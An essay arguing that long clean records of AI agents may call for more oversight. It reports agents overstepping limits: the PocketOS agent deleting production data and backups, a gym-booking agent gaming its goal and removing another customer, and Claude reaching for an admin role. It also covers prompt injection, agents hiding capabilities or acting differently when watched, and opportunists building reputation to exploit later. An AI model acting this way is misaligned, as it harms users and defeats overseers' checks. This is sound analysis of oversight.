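# Why long, clean track records may justify more oversight of AI agents, not less

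## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using tools, accounts or other software. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of system that powers chatbots. An agent differs in the software around the model, which turns some of the model's output into a command, a payment, an email or a change to a file. NIST, the US standards institute, gives a similar definition in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), in which an agent consists of at least one generative model and software that equips it with tools. Anyone who deploys an agent has to decide how closely to supervise it. A common policy is earned autonomy, which means giving an agent more freedom as its successful record grows.

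Suppose a software company has run a coding agent for a year. The agent writes changes to the company's product, and an engineer reads every change before it goes in. The agent has finished several thousand tasks, and nobody knows of a fault in any of them. The owner now has to decide whether to stop reviewing the agent's changes, and whether to give it access to production, meaning the live systems and data that customers depend on. Until now, the agent has worked on copies.

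Companies are strongly tempted to answer yes to the first question because they no longer have time to read all the code. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. In it, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations already rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, so the bottleneck figure deserves some caution. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes roughly 90% of the code for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's position is that nobody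 keeps a complete picture of that code in their head.

The second decision looks different in light of an incident at PocketOS, a rental-management platform, where a coding agent deleted the entire production database and all the backups in April 2026. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. By the founder's account in Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent was working in a staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the live system, when it ran into a problem with credentials and tried to fix it. It used an API token, a kind of software key, that was meant for a limited function but opened much of the company's cloud infrastructure. The owner in the invented case should therefore find out what the agent can already reach before debating what to give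 it.

### Four parts of oversight

Oversight is everything that lets people prevent, notice or reverse an agent's bad actions, and it has four parts. Approval comes before an action, when the engineer reads the change and accepts or refuses it. Monitoring happens during the work, when a person or a program watches and can interrupt. Audit comes afterwards, when someone examines what the agent did and undoes it if that is still possible. Limits on access apply the whole time, and they are the only part that does not depend on someone noticing a problem. For example, an agent without access to the production database cannot delete it.

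Governments use much the same division. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, has separate entries for mandatory human approval, live monitoring and interruption, and auditing with reversibility. It also calls for least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* describes a framework that likewise lists limits on tools and data separately from checkpoints for human approval.

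The owner can change each part independently. The company could stop approving every change, keep the agent away from production, and have an engineer audit a random tenth of its finished work. It could also have the engineer keep reading every change but give the agent access to production, which would look stricter but might well be more dangerous. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, makes a related distinction between the tools an agent has and how far it operates without its user. An agent that can only call a calculator may run all day unwatched, while an agent with many tools may stop to ask for feedback. The essay also treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. That is useful for the owner because several thousand good changes are mostly evidence of capability, and a very capable agent can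 still be required to ask first.

"More oversight" need not mean approving every step, and there is good evidence that approving every step is a poor form of it. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code for most subscription plans. Instead of asking the user to approve individual actions, the software now runs each one through an automated classifier that tries to block destructive or irreversible ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that users had been approving 97% of the prompts. To test how carefully people read them, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, swap one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same ones. The testers' catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session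 to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

Anthropic sells the product and benefits if people leave it running, and the testers worked in a practice environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. An engineer guarding a real database would presumably do better than 13.6%. But the gap is more than sixfold. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that people read more carefully, and that their review is more useful, when the question is worth their attention. The classifier is not enough on its own either. The published counts imply that 110 of the 1,053 dangerous commands got past both the human and the machine, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

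### Insiders, tenure, stakes and precursors

The argument for caution about long records comes from the study of insiders. *Common Sense Guide* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) draws on more than 3,000 incidents that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute had collected. It defines an insider as someone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's critical assets. The definition does not require malice, and the guide also counts accidental harm.

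Applying the word "insider" to software stretches it. When CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, updated its insider threat guide in 2026, it covered the use of AI to deceive employees but left out the risk from AI agents themselves, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026). Rex Booth, the security chief at the identity-security firm SailPoint, goes further and counts AI agents operating inside a company as insiders, alongside its contractors and vendors. The broader usage suits the owner's problem better. In that usage, an insider is someone or something with legitimate access that could be used to do harm. The coding agent qualifies because it has a login and the engineers expect to see it at work, so calling it an insider makes no claim about its motives.

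Tenure is the time an insider has held a position of trust. A track record is the observed history of the insider's work, including how closely anyone observed it. The two tend to grow together in a human career, but an AI coding agent can complete thousands of tasks in a few weeks, so it may have a long track record after a short tenure. Long tenure does not rule out serious betrayal. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off for two decades.

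Stakes are the harm a single bad action could do with the access the agent holds. Gardner and colleagues define insider risk as impact together with likelihood, and a hypothetical example shows why the owner should consider both. Suppose the clean year justifies cutting the estimated chance of a destructive action to a tenth of what it was, and the company moves the agent from a test copy to production. On the test copy, the worst such action costs the company $1,000 of lost work. In production, it destroys the customer database and costs $1 million. The probability has fallen tenfold but the damage has grown a thousandfold, so the expected loss is a hundred times larger. The company is worse protected than it was on the first day, even though the agent has become more trustworthy per action.

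A precursor is a smaller violation or warning sign that comes before serious harm. Anthropic describes an internal incident that could have become one. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. A classifier caught the mismatch. Nobody can know whether anything worse would have followed, and precursors are usually much easier to recognise after the harm has happened. If nobody is checking when a precursor occurs, it goes unrecorded, and the record looks just as clean as if there had been no warning signs.

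### Three ways an agent can fail

An agent can simply make a mistake, such as misreading an ambiguous instruction or filling a gap in its knowledge with something plausible but false. A track record is roughly as informative about such mistakes as people hope. Thousands of routine changes with no known fault are decent evidence about the next routine change, provided the engineers reviewed them carefully enough to find faults. They are weaker evidence about repairing a live database, which the agent in the example has never done.

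An outsider can also manipulate the agent. The most common method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes a hypothetical attack of another kind. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains all of the agent's access, and starts altering contracts and approving payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action.

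A quiet year is almost no evidence about that kind of failure, since it may only mean that nobody attacked. Deliberate attacks provide far more evidence. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models running in the new default mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the automatic-review mode of its coding tool, Codex. OpenAI released a new version of that mode shortly before Anthropic published, so the comparison may be out of date. A company doing uneventful internal work could easily have had the same clean record with either agent. An attacker also gains more from hijacking an agent that can reach production than one that cannot.

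The remaining possibility is that the agent pursues an aim its owner does not share. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a mild case, in which an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list to get its user a place. The user had asked for the booking but had not approved the method, and the agent could not put the other customer back. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means achieving the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The more serious version involves concealment. The agencies warn in their joint guidance that agents may behave differently while being evaluated, and that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their capabilities.

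A clean record is weakest as evidence against concealment, because an agent that shares its owner's aims and an agent that behaves well because someone is watching will both produce several thousand good changes. The record is better evidence against a milder problem, crude shortcut-taking like the gym assistant's. Close observation would probably expose that behavior, so a year without such episodes is some evidence that the agent doesn't do it.

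NIST similarly distinguishes between attacks on a model, backdoors planted in it, and uncompromised models that pursue misaligned objectives. A backdoor is best thought of as manipulation from before the record began, which makes it especially hard to detect from the record. A real incident can fit more than one category. The OECD entry on PocketOS describes a misinterpreted task, which is a mistake, but the founder's account could equally describe an agent forcing its way past an obstacle to finish the task.

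### Two forms of the thesis

In its strong form, the thesis is that the longer an insider has held a position of trust, the more closely others should scrutinize them, even if their job and access have stayed the same. This runs against most people's instincts, and it requires some reason to think that time itself adds danger. One such reason would be that reviewers relax over time. Singapore's regulator, quoted in Computer Weekly, has identified automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system because it has performed reliably in the past, as a problem for agents specifically.

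Under the moderate form, scrutiny should depend on the stakes, and tenure alone should never lower it. Both forms require more review if the coding agent receives production access, but only the strong form requires more if the agent keeps the same restricted access for another year. Under the moderate form, other evidence, such as a hard test or a closely observed record on the same kind of task, could still justify less scrutiny. The joint guidance from the six agencies is close to this position, and recommends that organisations classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and choose safeguards to match.

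The opposing view is that human attention is scarce and a long, well-observed record is real evidence of reliability, so a company that watches a proven agent as closely as a new one wastes effort that riskier work needs. Supporters of this view can cite the same guidance, because the agencies also recommend graduated autonomy, which means giving an agent more independence in steps, with human oversight throughout and a way to withdraw that independence after a failure.

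## How a clean record is turned into more freedom

Giving an agent more independence in steps requires rules for when it has done enough to move up, and several groups published such rules in 2026. *The Agentic Trust Framework*, from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, describes four levels named after human jobs. An Intern agent can only read data and write reports. A Junior agent proposes actions, and a person must approve each one. A Senior agent acts within set limits and notifies people afterwards, while a Principal agent runs its own area of work and brings people only the unusual cases. An agent must spend at least two weeks as an Intern, four as a Junior and eight as a Senior, so it could reach the top level in 14 weeks.

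The coding agent from the earlier example is roughly a Junior, because an engineer accepts or refuses every change. To become a Senior, it would need accuracy above 95%, no critical incidents, a security test, evidence of business value, and sign-off from its technical owner, the business owner and the security team. Adversarial testing, in which people try to make the agent misbehave, is required only for promotion to Principal. That seems late, since a Senior agent already acts without asking.

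Woodruff (2026) reported in *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions* that two organisations, one of them a team at Microsoft, built software to this specification within 30 days of its publication. Woodruff wrote the framework and runs a company that sells help with implementing it.

### Scoring the record

*Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026) describes the scoring in much more detail. Control software outside the agent keeps a log that the agent cannot edit, and uses it to score five behaviours from 0 to 1. The default weights in the overall score are in brackets.

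- **Self-assessment** (30%): does the agent's stated confidence match how often the control software permits its actions?
- **Judgment** (25%): does it ask a person for help at the right moments?
- **Effectiveness** (20%): does it reach the goals it declared?
- **Precision** (15%): how rarely does it have to undo its own steps?
- **Adaptability** (10%): does it change its approach after a refusal?

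None of these five metrics measures harm directly. An agent could confidently take a permitted but damaging action, never reverse it, and still score well on all five.

A new agent starts at 0.5 on each behaviour. The software recommends promotion once every score clears the operator's threshold and is based on at least 20 sessions, no score is declining, and nothing seriously bad has happened in the past 30 days. A person must then approve the promotion. In Sato's illustration, a travel-booking agent earns its promotion after 30 sessions with an overall score of 0.87. Its judgment score of 0.88 is based on only three or four requests for help, which is little evidence for the measure Sato considers the most strategically important.

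The draft has less authority than its format suggests. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document hosted by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone can write an Internet-Draft, and these drafts have no formal status, according to the IETF's *Internet-Drafts* page. When Sato filed the previous version in June 2026, the IETF's tracker listed it as an individual submission with no responsible area director. The current version expires in March 2027.

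Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, use a simpler measure, the correction rate. They divide an agent's outputs on one skill into equal batches and calculate the share of each batch that a person had to correct. The skill moves up a tier if the rate is below a fixed limit, the rate is lower than it was three batches earlier, and a person authorises the move. If a validated automatic quality scorer exists, enough outputs must also pass its check. Applied literally, the formula would never promote an agent that needed no corrections from the start, because its rate could not fall below zero.

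A more serious problem is that few corrections may mean the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this and recommend periodically planting known errors to test whether reviewers catch them. The alliance's framework has the same weakness, because it also expects people to accept more than 95% of a Junior agent's recommendations before the agent moves up. Claude Code users approve permission prompts at an even higher rate, so an agent could meet that threshold with reviewers who barely read anything.

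The evidence that any of these ladders promotes the right agents is weak. Weber and Taneja's pilot had an AI judge score the quality of answers to 40 to 60 prompts per condition, but it did not test the promotion rules. The alliance offers one favourable anecdote from a healthcare IT team, and Sato's numbers are invented for illustration.

### Losing freedom again

The schemes generally make demotion faster than promotion. In the alliance's framework, any significant incident automatically demotes a Principal agent. Weber and Taneja demote a skill automatically when its correction rate rises too high or the work becomes too unfamiliar. But the correction-rate trigger may work less well once a skill is autonomous, because people then step in only for exceptions and will record fewer corrections whether or not the work is good.

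Oddly, Sato's rules let operators automate only the least urgent class of reductions in authority, while more urgent ones wait for a person's approval. An agent with a serious violation could therefore keep its level of authority until somebody responds. After 30 to 60 days of inactivity, depending on the behaviour, a score moves at least halfway back to its starting value of 0.5. But any new event restarts the inactivity period, so an agent that works every day can keep its good scores indefinitely.

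### The case for relaxing

The best argument for these schemes is that ignoring a good record wastes evidence. Sato compares an agent deployed yesterday with one that has completed 200 well-behaved sessions over three months. If both hold the same permissions, the company is making no use of those three months of evidence. Fixed permissions may also be too generous. In the blog post *Earned, Not Configured*, shyanming calls them a snapshot of one person's guess on one afternoon. A company that uses the record can also take freedom away from an agent that is getting worse.

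Review also takes time. If the engineer can read 20 changes a day properly and the agent now produces 100, reading all of them gives each a fifth of the attention it needs. If the record justifies letting 80 routine changes through without review, the engineer can concentrate on the 20 that touch payments or customer data, and may well catch more of the faults that matter. The alliance lists approval fatigue among the main risks of its Junior level, and Anthropic's test of permission prompts suggests this concern is justified.

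Companies also start new employees on small tasks with close review, and most would struggle to keep experienced staff if they never relaxed that supervision. There is also a safety argument for starting with little authority. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a framework for long-lived personal agents, grades authority from 0 to 4 so that an agent makes its early mistakes while they can do little harm.

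The case for giving agents more freedom after a clean record is most convincing when mistakes are small and easy to undo. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes giving agents with good reputations standing permissions for routine tasks of that kind. For high-stakes work such as healthcare, it calls for permissions that adapt to the risk.

### The precedent from manufacturing

Factories have rewarded good records with lighter inspection for decades. In acceptance sampling, an inspector examines a random sample from each lot, meaning a batch of one product, and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on the defects in the sample. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), known as MIL-STD-105E, starts with normal inspection and then switches by fixed rules:

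- **Normal to reduced:** at least the last ten lots have passed, the defects in their samples total no more than a set limit, production is steady, and reduced inspection is considered desirable.
- **Reduced to normal:** a lot fails or is borderline, production becomes irregular or delayed, or other conditions justify the change.
- **Normal to tightened:** two lots fail out of five or fewer in a row.
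- **Tightened to normal:** five lots in a row pass.
- **Tightened to stopped:** the number of failed lots under tightened inspection reaches five. Sampling resumes only after corrective action.

The Department cancelled the standard in 2008, according to an editor's note on Yeung's forum thread *MIL-STD-105E Sample Size* (2004), but its successors kept the approach. *MIL-STD-1916* also requires the government to find the contractor's quality system satisfactory before inspection can be relaxed. Under the international standard, ISO 2859-1, one rejected batch ends reduced inspection, as SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* shows.

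The foreword to MIL-STD-105E bases the method on lots produced "in a stable environment", which implicitly assumes that the process does not change when it is inspected less. A lathe cuts bolts the same way whether the inspector measures fifty of them or twenty. The assumption is reasonable for an agent's honest mistakes, since a model that misreads ambiguous instructions will probably misread them at the same rate when nobody checks. It is a bad one for an agent that behaves well because someone is watching, or for an attacker who waits until checks become less frequent.

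The Department's sampling plans are also poorly suited to rare disasters. The lowest defect rate they cover is 0.01%, or one in 10,000, and the Department considered them unsuitable where the acceptable rate is measured in parts per million. One deleted customer database per 10,000 actions would be too many for the owner of the coding agent.

### A limit that no record can raise

Manufacturers apply a separate rule to defects they cannot tolerate. GD-OTS's *Q716 Sampling Procedures* (2020), a US munitions maker's requirements for its suppliers, allows the switching rules but mandates 100% inspection of critical and safety characteristics, however many good lots came before.

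Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose a similar compromise for an agent's access. They accept that a good record can earn more authority, but object to letting performance raise the outer limit. In their model, the user fixes a ceiling, B, when first granting permission. B is the set of effects the agent could ever be allowed to have under that grant. The system may propose more or less authority as evidence comes in, but the agent receives only the part that falls inside the ceiling:

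active authority = proposed authority ∩ B

Only a new grant from the user can replace B. The blogger shyanming describes the same arrangement less formally, with an agent's record determining how much freedom it gets, up to a limit set by policy.

The owner of the coding agent might set a ceiling on its permissions that includes merging changes into the test copy but excludes any access to production. After several thousand good changes, the agent could merge without asking, but no number of good changes would let it delete the customer database. In the earlier example, the worst single action would still cost $1,000, however much the company trusted the agent.

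Zhang and Zhang give two reasons why a clean record should not change the limit on an agent's freedom. Competence does not show that an agent can resist prompt injection. The agent also helps to produce much of the evidence, such as test results and task histories, so it partly controls the case for giving it more freedom. They add a separate safeguard for changes to the agent or its work. The grant of freedom lists the kinds of change that leave it in force, and any other change, such as an unlisted new tool or a move from testing to deployment, suspends it.

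In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent's effects stay within a fixed ceiling, but only if a monitor outside the agent's control checks every relevant action and correctly bounds what that action can do. A token with overly broad permissions, like the one at PocketOS, could break this assumption. Zhang and Zhang have not measured how often their model would interrupt useful work, and they leave tests of staged authority under the ceiling to future experiments in sandboxes or simulated trading.

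The weakest point of the compromise is the user, who can always issue a new grant. This could easily happen in Sato's scheme, where the software recommends raising the agent's "mandate ceiling" by one level, the person reads a favourable summary of the agent's record, and a new credential is issued. Formally, a human has made a new decision, but the limit has still risen because of the agent's record.

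### Less monitoring, more access, or both

A company can change an agent's monitoring and access independently, but promotion often changes both at once. The clearest case is *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a design from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. It scores agents over their last 50 actions, which a busy coding agent could take in an afternoon. The top tier gives an agent full access and replaces human approval with audit after the fact. The design still inserts test cases with known right answers into the agent's work, and demotes the agent at once if its safety score falls too low.

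| Scheme | Monitoring after promotion | Access after promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, Junior to Senior | Approval of each action ends; people receive notices, and automated monitoring grows | Wider: the agent can use credentials and trigger other workflows |
| Sato | Fewer compulsory pauses for a person | Wider: a higher authority limit and, if the operator chooses, restricted data |
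| Weber and Taneja, Draft to Autonomous | Approval ends; automated checks continue | The same skill, now used without permission |
| AWS, Trusted to Autonomous | Audit after the fact only | Full |
| Department of Defense, normal to reduced | Smaller samples | Unchanged |
| Zhang and Zhang | Unchanged: the monitor still checks every protected action | Wider, up to the ceiling |

Acceptance sampling is therefore a weaker precedent for these ladders than it first appears. A supplier with ten good lots gets lighter inspection of the same bolts. The alliance, Sato and AWS would relax human review while also letting the agent do more, so the company would see less of the agent's work when a bad action can do more harm. The alliance would reply that automated monitoring takes over from people, and the results for Anthropic's classifier partly support this. But the monitoring would have to be good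 at spotting the failures that come with the new access, and a record from the old job cannot show that it is.

The owner could avoid the problem by changing one thing at a time. If the coding agent must have production access, the engineer could keep reading every change that reaches production until the agent has built up a record there. This takes more of the engineer's time, but any later decision to relax oversight would be based on work done at the same stakes.

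## What a clean record can and cannot show

If the engineer keeps reading every change and the coding agent completes 1,000 tasks without a fault, the owner can calculate how high the agent's failure rate could still plausibly be. The calculation is short, but it depends on assumptions that a company can easily violate without noticing, and it works much better for honest mistakes than for deliberate betrayal.

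### The rule of three

Call the unknown chance of failure on each task p. The chance of getting through one task without failing is 1 − p, so if the tasks are independent, the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a long clean record becomes. Statisticians usually draw the line at the failure rate where a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

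(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 1,000 clean tasks, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%.

Surgeons have the same problem with complications they have never seen. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons use the rule of three for series of more than 30 patients. By that rule, a surgeon with no deaths in 60 operations could still have a death rate as high as 5%.

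The bound means that an agent with a failure rate above 0.3% would produce such a clean record less than one time in 20. It doesn't mean that the agent's failure rate is 0.3%, or even that it is probably close to that. If a company choosing between agents tries 20 that each fail on 0.3% of tasks, about one will finish 1,000 tasks without a failure by luck. If the company promotes whichever agent has a clean record, it will pick that one.

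The tasks also have to be independent. Suppose the 1,000 changes came from 20 projects, and the agent either copes with a project's code or doesn't. The owner then has closer to 20 observations than 1,000, and the agent could still fail on about 14% of new projects.

The past tasks must also resemble the future ones. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a strict version of this rule, in which each agent has a separate trust score for each domain. An agent with an excellent score in coding starts from a neutral 0.5 the first time it does medical work.

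An agent can also influence which tasks end up in its record. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who sees how well an agent performs only on the tasks she gives it. An agent that expects to fail can report low confidence so that the user does the task herself and the failure never happens. An honest agent would also report low confidence, and the owner should want it to. But in both cases the record covers only the easier tasks, so it is poor evidence of what would happen if the company sent the agent everything.

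### How trust scores use the record

Many trust scores for agents use the Beta distribution, which *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) applied to reputation in online commerce. The distribution weights each possible success rate between 0 and 1 by how plausible it is. Its shape depends on two numbers, α and β, which behave like counts of successes and failures. Beta(1, 1) treats all success rates as equally plausible. Each success then adds 1 to α, each failure adds 1 to β, and the average of the distribution is α / (α + β).

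After 1,000 clean tasks, the owner who started from Beta(1, 1) has Beta(1001, 1), with an average success rate of 1001/1002, or about 99.9%. About 95% of the probability lies on failure rates below 0.3%, which agrees with the rule of three. Unlike the rule of three, the Beta distribution lets the owner start from a different opinion and keep updating after a failure.

An agent's score depends heavily on which part of the distribution a scheme uses. *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a protocol for controlling what agents may see and change, scores an agent on its last 100 operations and considers it for promotion if the distribution's mean exceeds a threshold such as 0.98. Starting from Beta(1, 1), an agent with one failure in those 100 operations would pass with a score of 100/102, just over 0.98. Even 100 perfect operations rule out only failure rates above about 3%. The score excludes all earlier operations,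 even if there were thousands.

A more cautious scheme, from *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, scores agents for high-stakes decisions by the Wilson lower bound, a standard formula for the lowest success rate reasonably consistent with the data. For a clean record of n tasks, it simplifies to n / (n + 3.84). An agent with ten successes out of ten has a raw score of 1 but a Wilson score of only 0.72, and needs about 380 clean tasks to reach 0.99. The scheme also moves an idle agent's score halfway back to 0.5 every 30 days.

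*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) makes two other changes to the Beta score. It multiplies the old counts by a forgetting factor before adding each new result, so recent behaviour matters more, and it counts each failure several times. With a triple penalty, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time settles at a score of 0.75. These changes make sense for an agent that sometimes fails visibly. But if an agent has a clean record, the penalty never applies, and the forgetting factor shrinks the initial doubt along with the old successes. With a factor of 0.99, the score is based on roughly the last 100 tasks, yet it is above 0.999 after 500 clean ones.

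### Failures that nobody notices

A failure spoils the record only if someone notices it. Let d be the probability that the engineer notices a failure when one happens. The chance of a noticed failure on any task is then p × d. A clean record of n tasks limits that product to about 3/n, so the limit on the failure rate itself is:

p ≤ 3 / (n × d)

If the engineer catches half of all failures, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate after 1,000 clean tasks doubles to 0.6%. If the engineer catches only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that testers caught in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, the bound rises to 2.2%. At that rate, about one failure in 45 tasks, an agent would still have about a 5% chance of getting through all 1,000 without a noticed failure.

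If the chance of detecting a failure changes over the course of the record, the owner can add up the detection probabilities for all the tasks and use the total in place of n × d. Suppose the engineer catches 80% of failures in the first 1,000 tasks and 5% in the next 9,000. The first group counts as 800 fully observed tasks, and the second, though nine times larger, counts as only 450. The additional 9,000 tasks make the record ten times longer but lower the bound only from about 0.38% to 0.24%.

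Nobody can work out the detection rate, d, from the clean record itself. An agent that often fails but is never reviewed has the same clean record as one that never fails under careful review. The company has to measure d separately, for example with the planted errors that Weber and Taneja recommend. It should also give less weight to the latest tasks, since some faults take weeks to surface.

### A longer record at higher stakes

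Multiplying the bound on the failure rate by the loss from one failure gives a bound on the expected loss per task. After 1,000 clean tasks on the test copy, where the worst failure costs $1,000, the bound is 0.3% of $1,000, or $3 a task.

Now suppose the agent has completed 10,000 clean tasks and the company gives it production access, where the worst failure costs $1 million. The bound on the failure rate has fallen to 0.03%, but the bound on the expected loss is now $300 a task (0.03% of $1 million). That is a hundred times larger than before, even though the record is ten times longer. The agent would need a million clean tasks to bring the bound back to $3.

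More generally, the bound is 3 × L / n, where L is the loss from one failure and n is the length of the clean record. The bound rises if L grows faster than n, so doubling the clean record justifies at most doubling the stakes. Even that is generous, because it assumes that the agent fails no more often in production than on the test copy and that the engineer notices every failure.

However, an upper bound is not a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% bounds to be conservative can backfire when they feed into later decisions, and recommends using all the available information and the full range of uncertainty. Combining bounds makes this worse. If a disaster requires both a destructive command and a failed backup, multiplying their upper bounds gives a figure much more pessimistic than a 95% bound, a problem that *Estimating Risk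 when Zero Events have been Observed* also identifies.

The owner can use averages from the Beta distribution to check whether the comparison still holds. The last row below assumes that the owner already expected one failure in 10,000 tasks, with as much confidence as about 10,000 earlier observations would give.

| Method | Expected loss per task: 1,000 clean tasks, $1,000 at stake | Expected loss per task: 10,000 clean tasks, $1 million at stake | Increase |
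|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound from the rule of three | $3 | $300 | 100 times |
| Average, all failure rates equally plausible at first | $1 | $100 | 100 times |
| Average, one failure in 10,000 expected at first | $0.09 | $50 | 550 times |

The optimistic owner's figures are lower in both columns but rise much more from the first to the second. Someone who already thought the agent was very reliable learns less from another 9,000 good tasks, while the stakes still rise a thousandfold. Production access may be worth $50 or even $300 a task to the company, but the owner should make that comparison openly rather than assume the long record has dealt with the risk.

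### An agent that waits for an opening

All these calculations treat failure as possible on any task. That is reasonable for errors like misreading an instruction, but wrong for an agent that works honestly until a rare, valuable opportunity appears, such as a stray credential that would let it move money.

Suppose the owner thinks there is a 2% chance that the coding agent is an opportunist of this kind, and a 98% chance that it would never take an opening. The agent then completes 10,000 clean tasks. Let C be the chance that an opportunist would have produced this clean record. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent is an opportunist is now:

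(0.02 × C) / (0.02 × C + 0.98)

If none of the 10,000 tasks gave the agent an opportunity to misbehave, an opportunist would certainly have behaved well, so C is 1 and the probability is still 2%. The owner has learned a lot about the agent's competence, but nothing about what it would do if it came across a stray credential.

Suppose that one task in 1,000 held an opening, that an opportunist takes half of its openings, and that the company notices 80% of such acts. The chance of catching an opportunist on any given task is 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.0004. The chance that it gets through 10,000 tasks uncaught is (1 − 0.0004)^10,000, or about 1.8%. Using that for C lowers the probability from 2% to about 0.04%. If the owner can confirm from the logs that exactly ten openings came up, the probability falls to around 0.01%, because the owner no longer has to allow for the chance that there were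 fewer.

| Openings in 10,000 clean tasks | Share an opportunist takes | Share of those the company notices | Probability that the agent is an opportunist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | Any | 2% |
| About 10 | Half | 80% | 0.04% |
| About 10 | Half | 13.6% | 1.0% |
| About 10 | One in 20 | 80% | 1.3% |
| About 1 | Half | 80% | 1.3% |

The record is equally long in every row, but the answer changes with how often the agent faced temptation, how readily an opportunist would have given in, and how likely the company was to notice. If the next opening is worth $1 million, the expected loss from it is $10,000 in the first row and about $190 in the second. The record therefore has to include the tempting cases, and the owner has to know that it does.

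Ordinary reputation systems rarely record how much was at stake in each transaction. Aperjis, Miao and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Variable Temptations and Black Mark Reputations*, point out that eBay's summary score shows how many positive, neutral and negative ratings a seller has received, but not the prices of the items that received negative ratings. A seller could be honest about hundreds of cheap items and lie about one very expensive one. Similarly, the owner of an agent can learn little from 10,000 completed tasks unless someone has recorded what the agent could have gained or damaged on each.

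An opportunist may also ignore small openings, which makes the second row too optimistic. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) models when a government should use a double agent or a cracked code, given that using it risks revealing it. The best policy in the model is to wait until the stakes pass a threshold and then act. In one example, a die roll sets the stakes. Waiting for a three or higher earns $8.25 on average, acting on any roll earns $7, and holding out for a six loses $3. The best threshold is above the minimum but well below the maximum because waiting also has a cost.

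If an agent followed a threshold like that, its behavior in ten openings worth $100 each would be almost no evidence of how it would behave in one worth $1 million. Axelrod also warns that leaders may be most overconfident in predicting their opponents when the stakes become large. In a footnote on treaties, he suggests arranging the stages so that the stakes stay roughly even and no moment is especially worth a betrayal. The owner of the coding agent could similarly split up its access so that no single task puts the whole customer database within reach.

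### Why a patient deceiver builds a reputation first

The opportunist in the example behaves well only because nothing tempts it. A more sophisticated deceiver uses good behaviour to gain better opportunities to misbehave later. Economists worked out this logic in the 1980s.

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, considers someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. The other person can show reliability only through actions, and so has an incentive to behave reliably for a while and, in some situations, to exploit that reputation later. In one version of the model, one player chooses the size of a loan and the other, who may be a friend or an enemy, either invests it or defaults. The loans grow gradually as the borrower behaves well. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, similarly argue that an enemy has an incentive to act like a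 friend in order to have more opportunities in future.

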